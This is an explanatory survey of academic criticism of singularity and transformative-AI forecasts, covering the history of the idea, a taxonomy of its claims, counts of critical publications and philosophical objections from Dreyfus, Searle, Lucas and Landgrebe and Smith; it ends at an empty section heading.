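# Academic critics of singularity and transformative AI forecasts

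## What do singularity forecasts claim, and what counts as opposing them?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer follow events. Most versions of the idea rest on an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace until they far exceed human ability. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that such accelerating growth will occur and break the continuity of human history. Its supporters expect this growth to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Other forecasters predict only transformative AI, which would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, with or without a singularity.

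Scholars have made singularity forecasts since the 1960s, and other scholars have criticized them. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "the singularity" covers several predictions and a critic may be disputing only one.

### From Good to Bostrom

The worry that machines might surpass human intelligence is older than the argument that they would then keep accelerating. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than people do, and that the human species would then feel "greatly humbled". Turing gave no reason in that warning why machines would keep accelerating after passing people.

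In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

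Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, brought the word "singularity" into the discussion in 1983. John von Neumann had used it in a related way in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam described in 1958. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In his popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from exponential growth in computing. He expected machines to match the range and subtlety of human intelligence within a quarter century and dated the singularity to 2045.

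Two philosophers then gave the idea its best-known academic defences. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued in steps that, barring "defeaters" such as a war or a decision to stop, AI would match an average human's intelligence within centuries. Within decades of that it would surpass the most intelligent human, and within further decades it would be as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, kept the intelligence explosion but focused on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He dropped the word "singularity" because he thought people had used it confusedly and it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura".

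He had a point about the confusion. Chalmers finds at least three senses in use. Loosely, the word covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In what he calls the core sense it means Good's mechanism, machines designing better machines. In the strictest sense speed and intelligence go to infinity, and a little arithmetic shows how anyone could arrive at that. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and suppose the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

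2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings of speed would fit into four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules this out, but he thinks the process could still carry machines far past human capacity before it hit a limit. This argument concerns only speed, while Good's concerns the quality of the designs, and either could be right if the other were wrong.

The ambiguity has become a problem in 2026 because some leaders of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now say the singularity has started. OpenAI's chief executive claimed so in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October to expect rapid change, and he considers it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (*Import AI 477*, 2026).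 His reason is that AI has begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. That is good evidence of a singularity in the loose sense but, taken alone, rather weak evidence of one in the strict sense. Even agreement on a definition may not end the dispute. Fanie van Rooyen's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) reports that two South African experts agree on the test but disagree on whether the world has met it.

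Much of the criticism is decades old, so it helps to know what machines can do in December 2026. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), collects the main evidence. The length of software tasks that leading systems complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take, has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This year AI systems found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The research organisation METR finds that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and it thinks AI probably accounts for most of this acceleration.

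Critics who argued from what the machines of their day could not do have to revisit their arguments as machines improve. When The New Yorker profiled Bostrom in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, one reason for doubting him was that AI could barely guide a robot to open a door. Objections about growth rates, economics or ethics do not become outdated in the same way, though they may be wrong for other reasons.

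### Five claims that people run together

Williams divides the current forecast into imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. That works for an argument among people who already accept that machines can think well. The older literature needs a somewhat different division:

1. Machines can match human intelligence. Many researchers call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.
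2. They will do so soon.
3. Self-improvement will then run away. AI systems will improve the design or training of their successors, which will do the same, and the gains will accelerate.
4. The economy and society will change fast as a result.
5. The result may be catastrophic.

The claims are not fully independent, since nobody can hold both that machines will match people soon and that they never will. But people accept some claims and reject others in more combinations than one might expect.

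The philosopher John Searle denied that a program emulating a brain would thereby have a mind, but someone who agrees with him can still accept most of a singularity forecast. Chalmers replies by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. If machines produce superintelligent outputs, he argues, they will transform the world whether or not they understand anything. Even someone who thinks machines will never behave as intelligently as people could expect a runaway increase in intelligence from joining people to computers. Vinge thought this would probably be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than building it from scratch.

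Some people who believe in an intelligence explosion doubt the dates forecast for it. Chalmers defended the idea at length in 2010 but said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within the next three decades, though he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at more than one half. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded to study the explosion, said it did not know exactly when it would happen and did not consider it its job to predict whether the outcome would be good or bad. A missed date is therefore evidence against the forecast that set it, but only weak evidence against the idea of an intelligence explosion.

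In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad is prepared to grant, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he disputes what is supposed to happen afterwards. He formulates a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and continue until it produces a discontinuity in human history. He takes that quantity to be the general intelligence of self-improving machines. This requires more than fast progress. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is why most of the writers he discusses assume faster than exponential growth. A critic can therefore accept that AI is improving exponentially and still deny, without contradiction, that an intelligence explosion is coming.

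Rapid economic change is a further claim. Reporting on the meetings where Clark spoke, EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) cites an IMF staff note according to which infrastructure and adoption will shape the economic gains. A reader could accept that and still believe everything Clark says about AI in the laboratory. Williams points out that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, and someone who expects the same of AI need not think it any less intelligent. Conversely, Thorstad can reject the runaway without rejecting a group of weaker economic claims, which he sets aside and calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

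Kurzweil accepted the other four claims but expected the end of poverty and pollution rather than catastrophe. He acknowledged dangers, especially engineered viruses, but thought that giving up the technologies would make the dangers worse. Good went further and wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine" (quoted on organism.earth). In his most famous sentence, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers ends his quotation of the passage just before that condition, but Vinge and Bostrom, who both worried more about control, include it.

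### Four ways to say no

Someone who rejects one of these claims may think it is false, unproven, or wrong about the date, or may think the question itself is harmful or badly framed. These objections call for quite different replies.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. A disproof like this would settle the matter permanently if it worked. It is also the most vulnerable kind of argument, since a single machine that did what was supposed to be impossible would refute it.

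Thorstad mostly argues that runaway growth is unproven. He calls the growth claims extraordinary, meaning that they start with a low probability and need strong evidence to become credible, and he finds that their defenders have not produced it. He says outright that his reasons do not make a singularity physically impossible. Yet he also writes that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". A lack of proof supports that verdict only when combined with the low starting probability, so a reader who starts from a higher one could follow every step and end up undecided. New evidence could also meet the burden of proof and overturn this kind of opposition.

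Disputes about dates are the easiest to check, but they are also the hardest to sort into support for singularity forecasts and opposition to them. Bostrom, who wrote the influential book *Superintelligence*, was more sceptical about dates than the experts in the surveys he examined. Their median estimate was a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2075, and he objected that this left too little probability for later arrival.

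A complaint about harm or framing can be valid even if the forecast comes true. Thorstad quotes a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, which complained that people focus on "radical long-term outcomes" and neglect the many other opportunities and problems that AI brings. The New Yorker reported that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible, or a distraction from AI's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. Only the researchers who found his views implausible were saying he was wrong. Framing objections can also be technical. Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. A critic who denies this thinks that "far more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning, which is different from thinking that no machine will reach that level.

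The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows why the distinction matters. It is strong evidence against the claim that machines could never do original mathematics, and it should change most people's forecast dates. But it has almost no bearing on whether talk of superintelligence draws attention away from biased software.

Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show, at most, that forecasters are wrong about speed and scale, and leave the direction of change undisputed. This may well be true of the sceptics he has in mind, but he calls a sceptic "responsible" only if that person accepts rapid progress and does not assume that human abilities rest on mechanisms no machine could replicate. That definition excludes most of the people who would dispute the direction. A survey of academic opposition has to examine their arguments before deciding whether to exclude them.

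### What would make the opposition substantial

An academic critic here means someone who disputes a stated forecast, or an argument for it, in scholarly work or as a university researcher. Whether such critics amount to substantial opposition depends on which of five reasonable tests one uses.

- The number of critics. This is the obvious one, and it means little without some idea of how many scholars have defended the forecasts in print.
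- The standing of the venues. Thorstad published in *Philosophical Studies*, an established journal. Forecasters have to face the same standard: Vinge's essay was a symposium paper, Kurzweil's book was for the general public, and Clark's speech appeared in his own newsletter.
- The range of disciplines. If philosophers, economists and computer scientists find separate faults, a reply to one group leaves the others standing. If they all borrow one argument, they amount to one critic with many voices.
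- The strength of the arguments, which a headcount cannot measure. A single sound refutation would outweigh a hundred dismissive remarks.
- The share of the profession. Fifty critics could speak for most of a field or for a tiny fringe, and only surveys can tell which.

Silence makes opposition harder to identify. Chalmers observed in 2010 that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored the singularity, leaving it to internet forums, popular books and independent workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had caused "academic resistance". Scholars who find the idea too silly to discuss write no papers about it, and nor do those who have never heard of it. Publication counts miss the dismissive scholars, while surveys may include both groups, so the two tests can give different results for the same population without either being wrong.

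They also work better when applied to individual claims than to whole people. Chalmers is a defender of the singularity and Thorstad is a critic, but Chalmers publicly doubted that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, and Thorstad's argument does not depend on whether it does.

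## How much academic criticism has been published, and where?

Scholars have published at least forty works that dispute the singularity, the prospect of superintelligence or the dangers that others expect from it. About half appeared in three collections: a 2012 symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, a Springer book copyrighted the same year, and a special issue of the journal *Information* that ran from 2017 to 2019. Critics wrote between a fifth and two fifths of the contributions to each. The rest is scattered through philosophy journals, computing magazines, books and preprints, and more was still appearing in late 2026.

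### Three collections

The symposium was a response to Chalmers's 2010 defence of the intelligence explosion. Its guest editor, Uziel Awret (2012, *Introduction*), sought comments from philosophers, AI researchers, science fiction writers and biologists, among others, and also accepted unsolicited ones. He received 26 articles, enough for two issues.

Chalmers sorted these articles in his published reply. He is not a neutral judge, but he had read them all closely. He counted about four as wholeheartedly in favour of the singularity, about eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and about seven as wholeheartedly sceptical. His tally omits Richard Brown's article, which is about consciousness. If both sceptical groups count as critics, about ten of the 26 articles were critical.

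By Chalmers's reckoning, only about twelve of the symposium's articles dealt mainly with whether AI or a singularity would happen. The seven wholehearted sceptics were a minority of the contributors but wrote more than half of those articles. Most other contributors wrote about consciousness, personal identity or how to handle a singularity.

The seven critics came from different fields. Igor Aleksander and Drew McDermott were AI researchers, Selmer Bringsjord was a philosopher, Susan Greenfield a neuroscientist, Francis Heylighen a cyberneticist, Chris Nunn a psychiatrist and Arkady Plotnitsky a scholar of cultural studies. Of the seven, Chalmers thought only Bringsjord, McDermott and Plotnitsky engaged his arguments in detail. The mild sceptics, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jesse Prinz and the economist Robin Hanson, all engaged them at least a little. Awret and Chalmers are also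 named on a 2016 book that combines the symposium's two journal issues, so a count of publications could include the symposium twice.

The computer scientist Amnon Eden was the lead editor of the Springer book *Singularity Hypotheses*. In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) writes that he and his colleagues invited virtually every scientist and philosopher who had studied the subject, then asked known critics of each essay for a short rebuttal. The book's contents page lists 20 chapters and 21 of these rebuttals.

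The simplest way to count the critical chapters in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) is to use the editors' own label, "Skepticism", which covers six of the 20. One is the interim report of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman chaired and which was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion. Theodore Modis contributed "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti proposed a "slowdown hypothesis". In separate chapters, Diane Proudfoot and a team led by Bringsjord compared belief in the singularity to religious faith. The sixth chapter, by the physicist Eric Chaisson, fits the label less well. Eden explains that Chaisson accepts both acceleration and superintelligence, and denies only that their arrival would be a break in history.

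Each of the six sceptical chapters has at least one commentary, and together they have nine. Vinge wrote three of these, and Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote one each. The thirteen chapters between the editors' overview and the sceptical part have only twelve commentaries in total, and two of those chapters have none. The critics got a fair hearing, but they faced more replies per chapter than the people they were criticizing.

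The critics also faced an organised group. The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* counts four chapters by its researchers and associates. The sceptical part of the book has six chapters in total.

The special issue of *Information* had openly sceptical editors. Logan and Braga, in *AI and the Singularity*, warned in their call for papers that their own lead article was "quite critical of the notion", and they asked contributors to support or criticize it. The issue contains 19 papers, including an editorial. It has no sceptical part, so the counting rule has to come from the abstracts. Suppose a paper is critical if its abstract denies that machines will surpass human intelligence, or denies that human-level machines would bring a singularity. Four papers pass:

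- Adriana Braga and Robert Logan's lead article.
- Logan's paper arguing that computers cannot be conscious.
- Viorel Guliciuc's paper, which treats the singularity as a case of seeing patterns that are not there.
- A paper by Pei Wang, Kai Liu and Quinn Dougherty, who do research on general AI themselves and think it possible but not a road to an incomprehensible future.

Three more papers, by Melanie Mitchell, Paul Walton and Brett Lunceford, describe serious obstacles without quite denying the forecast. Including them brings the total to seven of 19. On the strict count, which excludes them, the editors who most wanted criticism published the smallest share of critical papers and wrote half of those themselves. Readers seem to have noticed the critical papers, since the two most cited on the journal's page are the lead article, with 84 citations, and Mitchell's, with 64. The editorial,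 reprinted by Logan and Braga (2020), is harder to classify. In its abstract, the editors say that no conclusion can be reached, but a few pages later they conclude that AI by itself "will never entirely replace human intelligence".

Under these rules, 20 of the 65 contributions across the three collections are critical, or 23 with the looser rule for *Information*. Either count is roughly a third, but this share shouldn't be generalized to the whole literature, because editors who want a debate seek out both sides.

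### The catalogues of scepticism

The most thorough lists of objections come from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies the safety of advanced AI and rejects most of the objections himself. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he answered a paper in which the computer scientist Toby Walsh gave six reasons for thinking a singularity possible but unlikely. Yampolskiy considered all six and leaned toward thinking a singularity likely.

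Four years later he published a general catalogue. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, describes no systematic search of the literature. He expanded earlier lists by Turing, the risk researcher Seth Baum, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the web developer Maciej Ceglowski, and he thanks Baum for sharing much of the relevant reading. He then sorted the objections into six groups:

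- priorities, with five objections, such as that superintelligence is too far off to worry about;
- technical issues, with thirteen, such as that self-improvement is impossible or that people can always turn the machine off;
- AI safety, with five, such as that nobody can do useful safety work yet;
- ethics, with four, such as that smarter beings deserve to win;
- bias, with six, such as that safety researchers do not write code;
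- miscellaneous, with two named objections and a remainder he considers too weak to describe.

Of these 35 named objections, perhaps seven dispute whether or how fast superintelligence will arrive. Most of the others are about whether it would be dangerous and what to do about it, so someone could agree with most of the list and still expect an intelligence explosion.

Yampolskiy's 2021 bibliography has 140 entries. About 31 are journalism, blog posts, talks, magazine pieces or pages from think tanks and similar organisations, and the rest, nearly four fifths, are more or less scholarly. That share overstates the amount of scholarly scepticism, because many of the scholarly entries defend the forecasts, report safety research or supply background. Judging by their titles and by how Yampolskiy uses them, about twenty of the scholarly works are themselves sceptical, as are almost as many blog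 posts, magazine pieces and talks.

Yampolskiy treats scepticism partly as something to be explained. He compares it to the denial of climate change, attributes it to ignorance of the literature, irrelevant expertise and conflicts of interest, and recommends countermeasures. He discloses that, as a safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished. He also grants that early sceptics improved AI research by challenging predictions of quick success. He concedes that AI safety began outside universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical, yet elsewhere in the same paper he objects when two critics claim that most leading researchers think a singularity very improbable.

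*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) is a longer catalogue that goes further in the same direction, sorting objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Its headings include "Crux of Time Illusion", "Something Else Takes Priority" and "Using History to Predict the Unpredictable Future", and the heading for miscellaneous items contains the word "Clueless". It draws heavily on newspapers, interviews and blogs, but also cites scholarly work by Mitchell, Baum and others. It separates "denialism", which dismisses the dangers altogether, from a more respectable scepticism about their extent, but answers both in much the same way.

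These two papers are hostile to the sceptics but can still be useful for finding their work. Someone who wants to rebut every objection has a reason to find them all, and the papers probably name more sceptics than any sceptic has. They are less reliable as guides to how good the objections are, because they classify objections as mistakes and have no category for one that turns out to be right. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) is more neutral but much briefer. It lists difficulties such as diminishing returns and physical limits on intelligence, and mentions that Modis had criticized the rigour of Kurzweil's evidence as early as 2006.

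### From Bostrom's book to 2026

A good deal of the criticism in Yampolskiy's bibliography dates from 2015 to 2018, the years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and much of it appeared in magazines that professional societies publish for computer scientists. Walsh presented his paper at a conference in 2016 and published it in *AI Magazine* in 2017, the same year Wilks wrote for the magazine. One 2017 issue of *Communications of the ACM* carried Alan Bundy's "Smart machines are not a threat to humanity" and a sceptical article by Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin. Among ethicists, Nicholas Agar published "Don't worry about superintelligence" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio wrote about "AI anxiety" in a journal of information science.

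Critics later published books, including Erik Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022).

The main recent critique in philosophy is Thorstad's 2024 paper. An undated abstract, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, says that the idea "has recently come under sustained criticism by academic philosophers". Its author goes on to defend part of the hypothesis, and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the opposition. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author wrote a full reply to the criticism, *Rebooting the Singularity*, which argues that even a weaker version of the hypothesis would be nearly as worrying for safety.

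The number of philosophers among the critics is harder to determine. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a preprint from November, cites three works of sceptical philosophical analysis in its appendix on critiques of the intelligence explosion: Thorstad's, a 2022 paper by Seewald, and Alexey Potapov's contribution to the *Information* special issue. Potapov is an odd choice, because his abstract attacks misconceptions about the singularity but also predicts a transition after which complexity will double in less than half a year. Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote four of the eleven critical or partly critical works cited in the appendix, two on the limits of self-improvement and the two catalogues. These include some of the best-known criticism of the forecasts, although he thinks the forecasts are probably right.

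Criticism has continued despite AI's achievements in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (October 2026) accepts that AI can now improve particular components of AI systems, but denies that this is close to a process that can sustain itself without people. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that the usual inference from autonomous language models to a near-term singularity is missing a step, and specifies what evidence would refute its position.

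Both papers show a shift in what critics deny. Several sceptics in 2012, and the editors of *Information* in 2017, held that machines could not have human intelligence. Thorstad and the 2026 preprints mostly set that claim aside and argue against runaway self-improvement. The sample is small, but the shift makes sense because it has become difficult to insist that there are things machines cannot do, while nobody has yet seen a machine improve itself without limit.

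The total of at least forty includes 20 critical pieces from the three collections, about 14 scholarly ones from Yampolskiy's 2021 bibliography, and about nine from the later papers and books and Modis's 2006 article. It is a minimum, biased towards work in English that somebody on the other side found worth answering. It can't be turned into a percentage, because none of the three surveys (Yampolskiy's 2021 catalogue, the 2018 review and the 2026 appendix) includes a count of critics and supporters. Producing one would require fixing a set of search terms, collecting every matching paper, and recording which claim each one accepts or denies.

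The table below groups the critics by discipline. Its coverage is weakest for economics. Hanson was the only economist in the 2012 symposium, and according to Awret he accepts all three premises of Chalmers's argument, so these collections provide very little evidence of what economists think.

| Discipline | Main venues | Representative authors | What they deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | *Philosophical Studies*; *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Thorstad; Bringsjord | That anyone has given good grounds to expect runaway growth (Thorstad); that ordinary computers could produce superintelligence (Bringsjord) |
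| Computer science | *AI Magazine*; *Communications of the ACM*; *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Walsh; McDermott; Aleksander | That a singularity is likely (Walsh); that greater-than-human AI would lead on to far greater AI (McDermott); that human-level AI is near (Aleksander) |
| Neuroscience, psychiatry and cybernetics | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Greenfield; Nunn; Heylighen | That intelligence is only a matter of processing information |
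| Physics and technological forecasting | *Singularity Hypotheses* | Chaisson; Modis | That superintelligence would be a break in history (Chaisson); that a singularity can happen (Modis) |
| Media and cultural studies | *Information*; *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Braga and Logan; Plotnitsky | That computers will be smarter than people (Braga and Logan); that arguments from brain emulation and evolution show AI will come soon (Plotnitsky) |
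| Economics | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Hanson | That the intelligence of individual machines, rather than of whole societies, is the thing to track |
| Ethics and technology studies | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*; *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology* | Agar; Johnson and Verdicchio | That superintelligence deserves the fear it attracts |

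## Why do some philosophers and cognitive scientists doubt general superintelligence?

The oldest objections to superintelligence come from philosophers who doubt that a computer could have a mind like ours. As Chalmers pointed out, singularity forecasts depend only on what machines do, so it matters whether an objection rules out intelligent behaviour or only understanding and consciousness. Of the main objections, only John Searle's makes no claim about behaviour. The rest include claims about what machines will be unable to do, and the AI systems of late 2026 are evidence for or against those claims.

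### Skill, understanding and proof

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, made his case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Roughly, he argued as follows:

1. Skilled people mostly rely on know-how, which they acquire by living in a body among things they care about.
2. Nobody can write this know-how out in full as facts and rules.
3. A computer can only work from facts and rules that somebody has written out.
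4. So computers will not match skilled people outside narrow, formal domains.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day. The best reply is that the third premise is no longer true, because a neural network learns from examples and nobody writes down what it learns. The first two premises may even help explain why AI built on hand-written rules stalled while machine learning advanced. By the 1992 edition, Dreyfus had exempted neural networks from the argument about rules, but he thought a network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalize as people do.

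That fallback position has held up poorly, since language models have no bodies, yet the best of them complete long programming jobs and help to prove theorems. Physical skill is a better basis for doubt. The AI practitioner Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith discuss it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a defence of their earlier book. They describe a practical intelligence that operates below consciousness, and they think no relevant training data could ever exist. This seems too strong, since a robot with cameras and touch sensors produces roughly this kind of data whenever it moves, though it may not produce enough.

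Searle's target was understanding. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, the man follows the rules, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle later turned the story into an argument:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they manipulate symbols by their form alone.
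2. Minds have semantic content, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The standard reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this ever since, but the dispute hardly matters for forecasting, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect.

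In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that computers have no beliefs, desires or motives, so there is no reason to fear that they will be motivated to harm anyone. But a chess program beats people without wanting to win, in Searle's sense of wanting, and a program that selects harmful actions would likewise do harm without wanting to.

The philosopher Tim Crane has a newer argument of the same type. According to the summary in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), having a mind partly means being an organism with a point of view, perhaps a single one. It is hard to see how a model that answers hundreds of thousands of people at once could have that. Crane may well be right, and this would bear on whether we owe such a system anything, but it is little evidence of how well the system can do research.

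Lucas, by contrast, aimed at something machines could not do. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which has an appendix arguing against him, quotes his 1961 statement of the theorem he relied on. Take any consistent formal system that is strong enough for simple arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a formula within it that says, in effect, "This formula is unprovable-in-the-system". If the system could prove the formula, the formula would be false, and the system would have proved a falsehood, which a consistent system cannot do. So the formula is unprovable, and therefore true. Lucas then reasoned:

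1. Any machine is equivalent to some formal system, so if it is consistent there is a true formula it cannot prove.
2. A human mathematician can see that this formula is true.
3. So no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

Hilary Putnam had already pointed out the main weakness, which is that the mathematician knows the formula is true only if she knows the system is consistent. She can prove only that if the system is consistent, the formula is true, and the machine can prove that too. Nobody can establish the consistency of a system as complicated as a brain or a large neural network, and people contradict themselves often enough that it is unclear whether they are consistent.

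*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), a preprint from September, applies the same theorem to language models and addresses the objection that a model could learn its way past the limit. It argues that each change to a model's weights during training defines a new finite system with its own undecidable proposition, so no amount of training can eliminate such propositions. Even if this argument is correct, it does not compare models with people. If a brain is also a finite system, a mathematician remains subject to the same limit after a lifetime of learning.

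AI's mathematical results don't strictly refute Lucas, because theorems with proofs are exactly what formal systems can reach. But they do make his argument less important. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, and the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, mentions an internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If people retain an advantage of the kind Lucas described, it covers specially constructed sentences about the machine itself, which nobody needs to decide in order to cure a disease or design a better chip.

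### The mathematics of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith make the boldest claim of any current critic. They hold that no machine will ever achieve AGI, for mathematical reasons:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, namely a living organism in a natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
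4. So no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that such a system generates.

By a complex system they mean more than a complicated one. Such a system evolves, stays out of equilibrium, depends on context and has no stable space of possible states. Its behaviour is also non-ergodic, which is the formal core of their case. A process is ergodic if the average over time along one history equals the average over all possible histories:

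lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

They borrow an example of failure from Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the wealth of a single player who keeps going is multiplied by about √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%. Over many rounds, almost every player loses nearly all their wealth, even though the average rises.

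Statistical learning theory provides the connection with AI. A learning algorithm looks for a model with a low average error on its training examples, and engineers use that average to estimate the error on future cases. The estimate is reliable if the training and future cases come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never provides one, so good training and test results give "no guarantee as to future performance".

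But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that something can't happen. School often prepares students for adult life, though nothing guarantees that it will. The gamble also causes some trouble for the argument, because it is non-ergodic and yet a few lines of code can model it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which may be true. If so, they need a further reason why those systems can't be modelled, because non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a process impossible to model.

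The brain poses a deeper problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They are strict materialists who hold that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they call intelligence. So at least one physical system copes with an open world without a complete mathematical model of it. They would presumably answer that a computer, unlike a brain, has to run a model, but that model doesn't have to be of a person. Chess programs beat grandmasters without simulating a grandmaster's nervous system, and a partial model may be good enough for most of what the forecasts require.

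Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive when they attack two common opposing arguments. One relies on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training on finite data will find them or that human behaviour is a fixed function.

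The other argument uses the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, which nobody could obtain. Even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain. This is a reasonable objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but advocates of brain emulation usually hope that a much coarser copy would be enough, and current AI does not depend on copying brains.

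Landgrebe and Smith's position looks weakest on the empirical evidence, although they begin with a fair complaint. SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard test of programming ability, with top scores near 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some reference solutions, a strong sign that the answers had leaked into training data. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test with private code when it was released, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this test was also harder.

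Leaked answers inflate scores, but some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions, which made the models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the audits provide no evidence against the possibility of AGI. To their credit, they do predict that machines will fail on tests with fresh material that developers kept out of training and cannot optimize for. They think no machine can handle sequences of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) that were absent from its training data.

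An open mathematical problem is a very good test of this kind. No solution to the Riemann hypothesis could have leaked into the training data, because nobody had one. Landgrebe and Smith could respond that mathematics is one of what they call logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and that the real test is ordinary life. That response would be consistent with their theory, but it would narrow their prediction considerably, since a proof is a sequence of tokens just as a conversation is. It would also allow for machines surpassing people in mathematics and perhaps in much of computer science, which is most of what believers in self-improving AI rely on.

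### The Ingenia theorem

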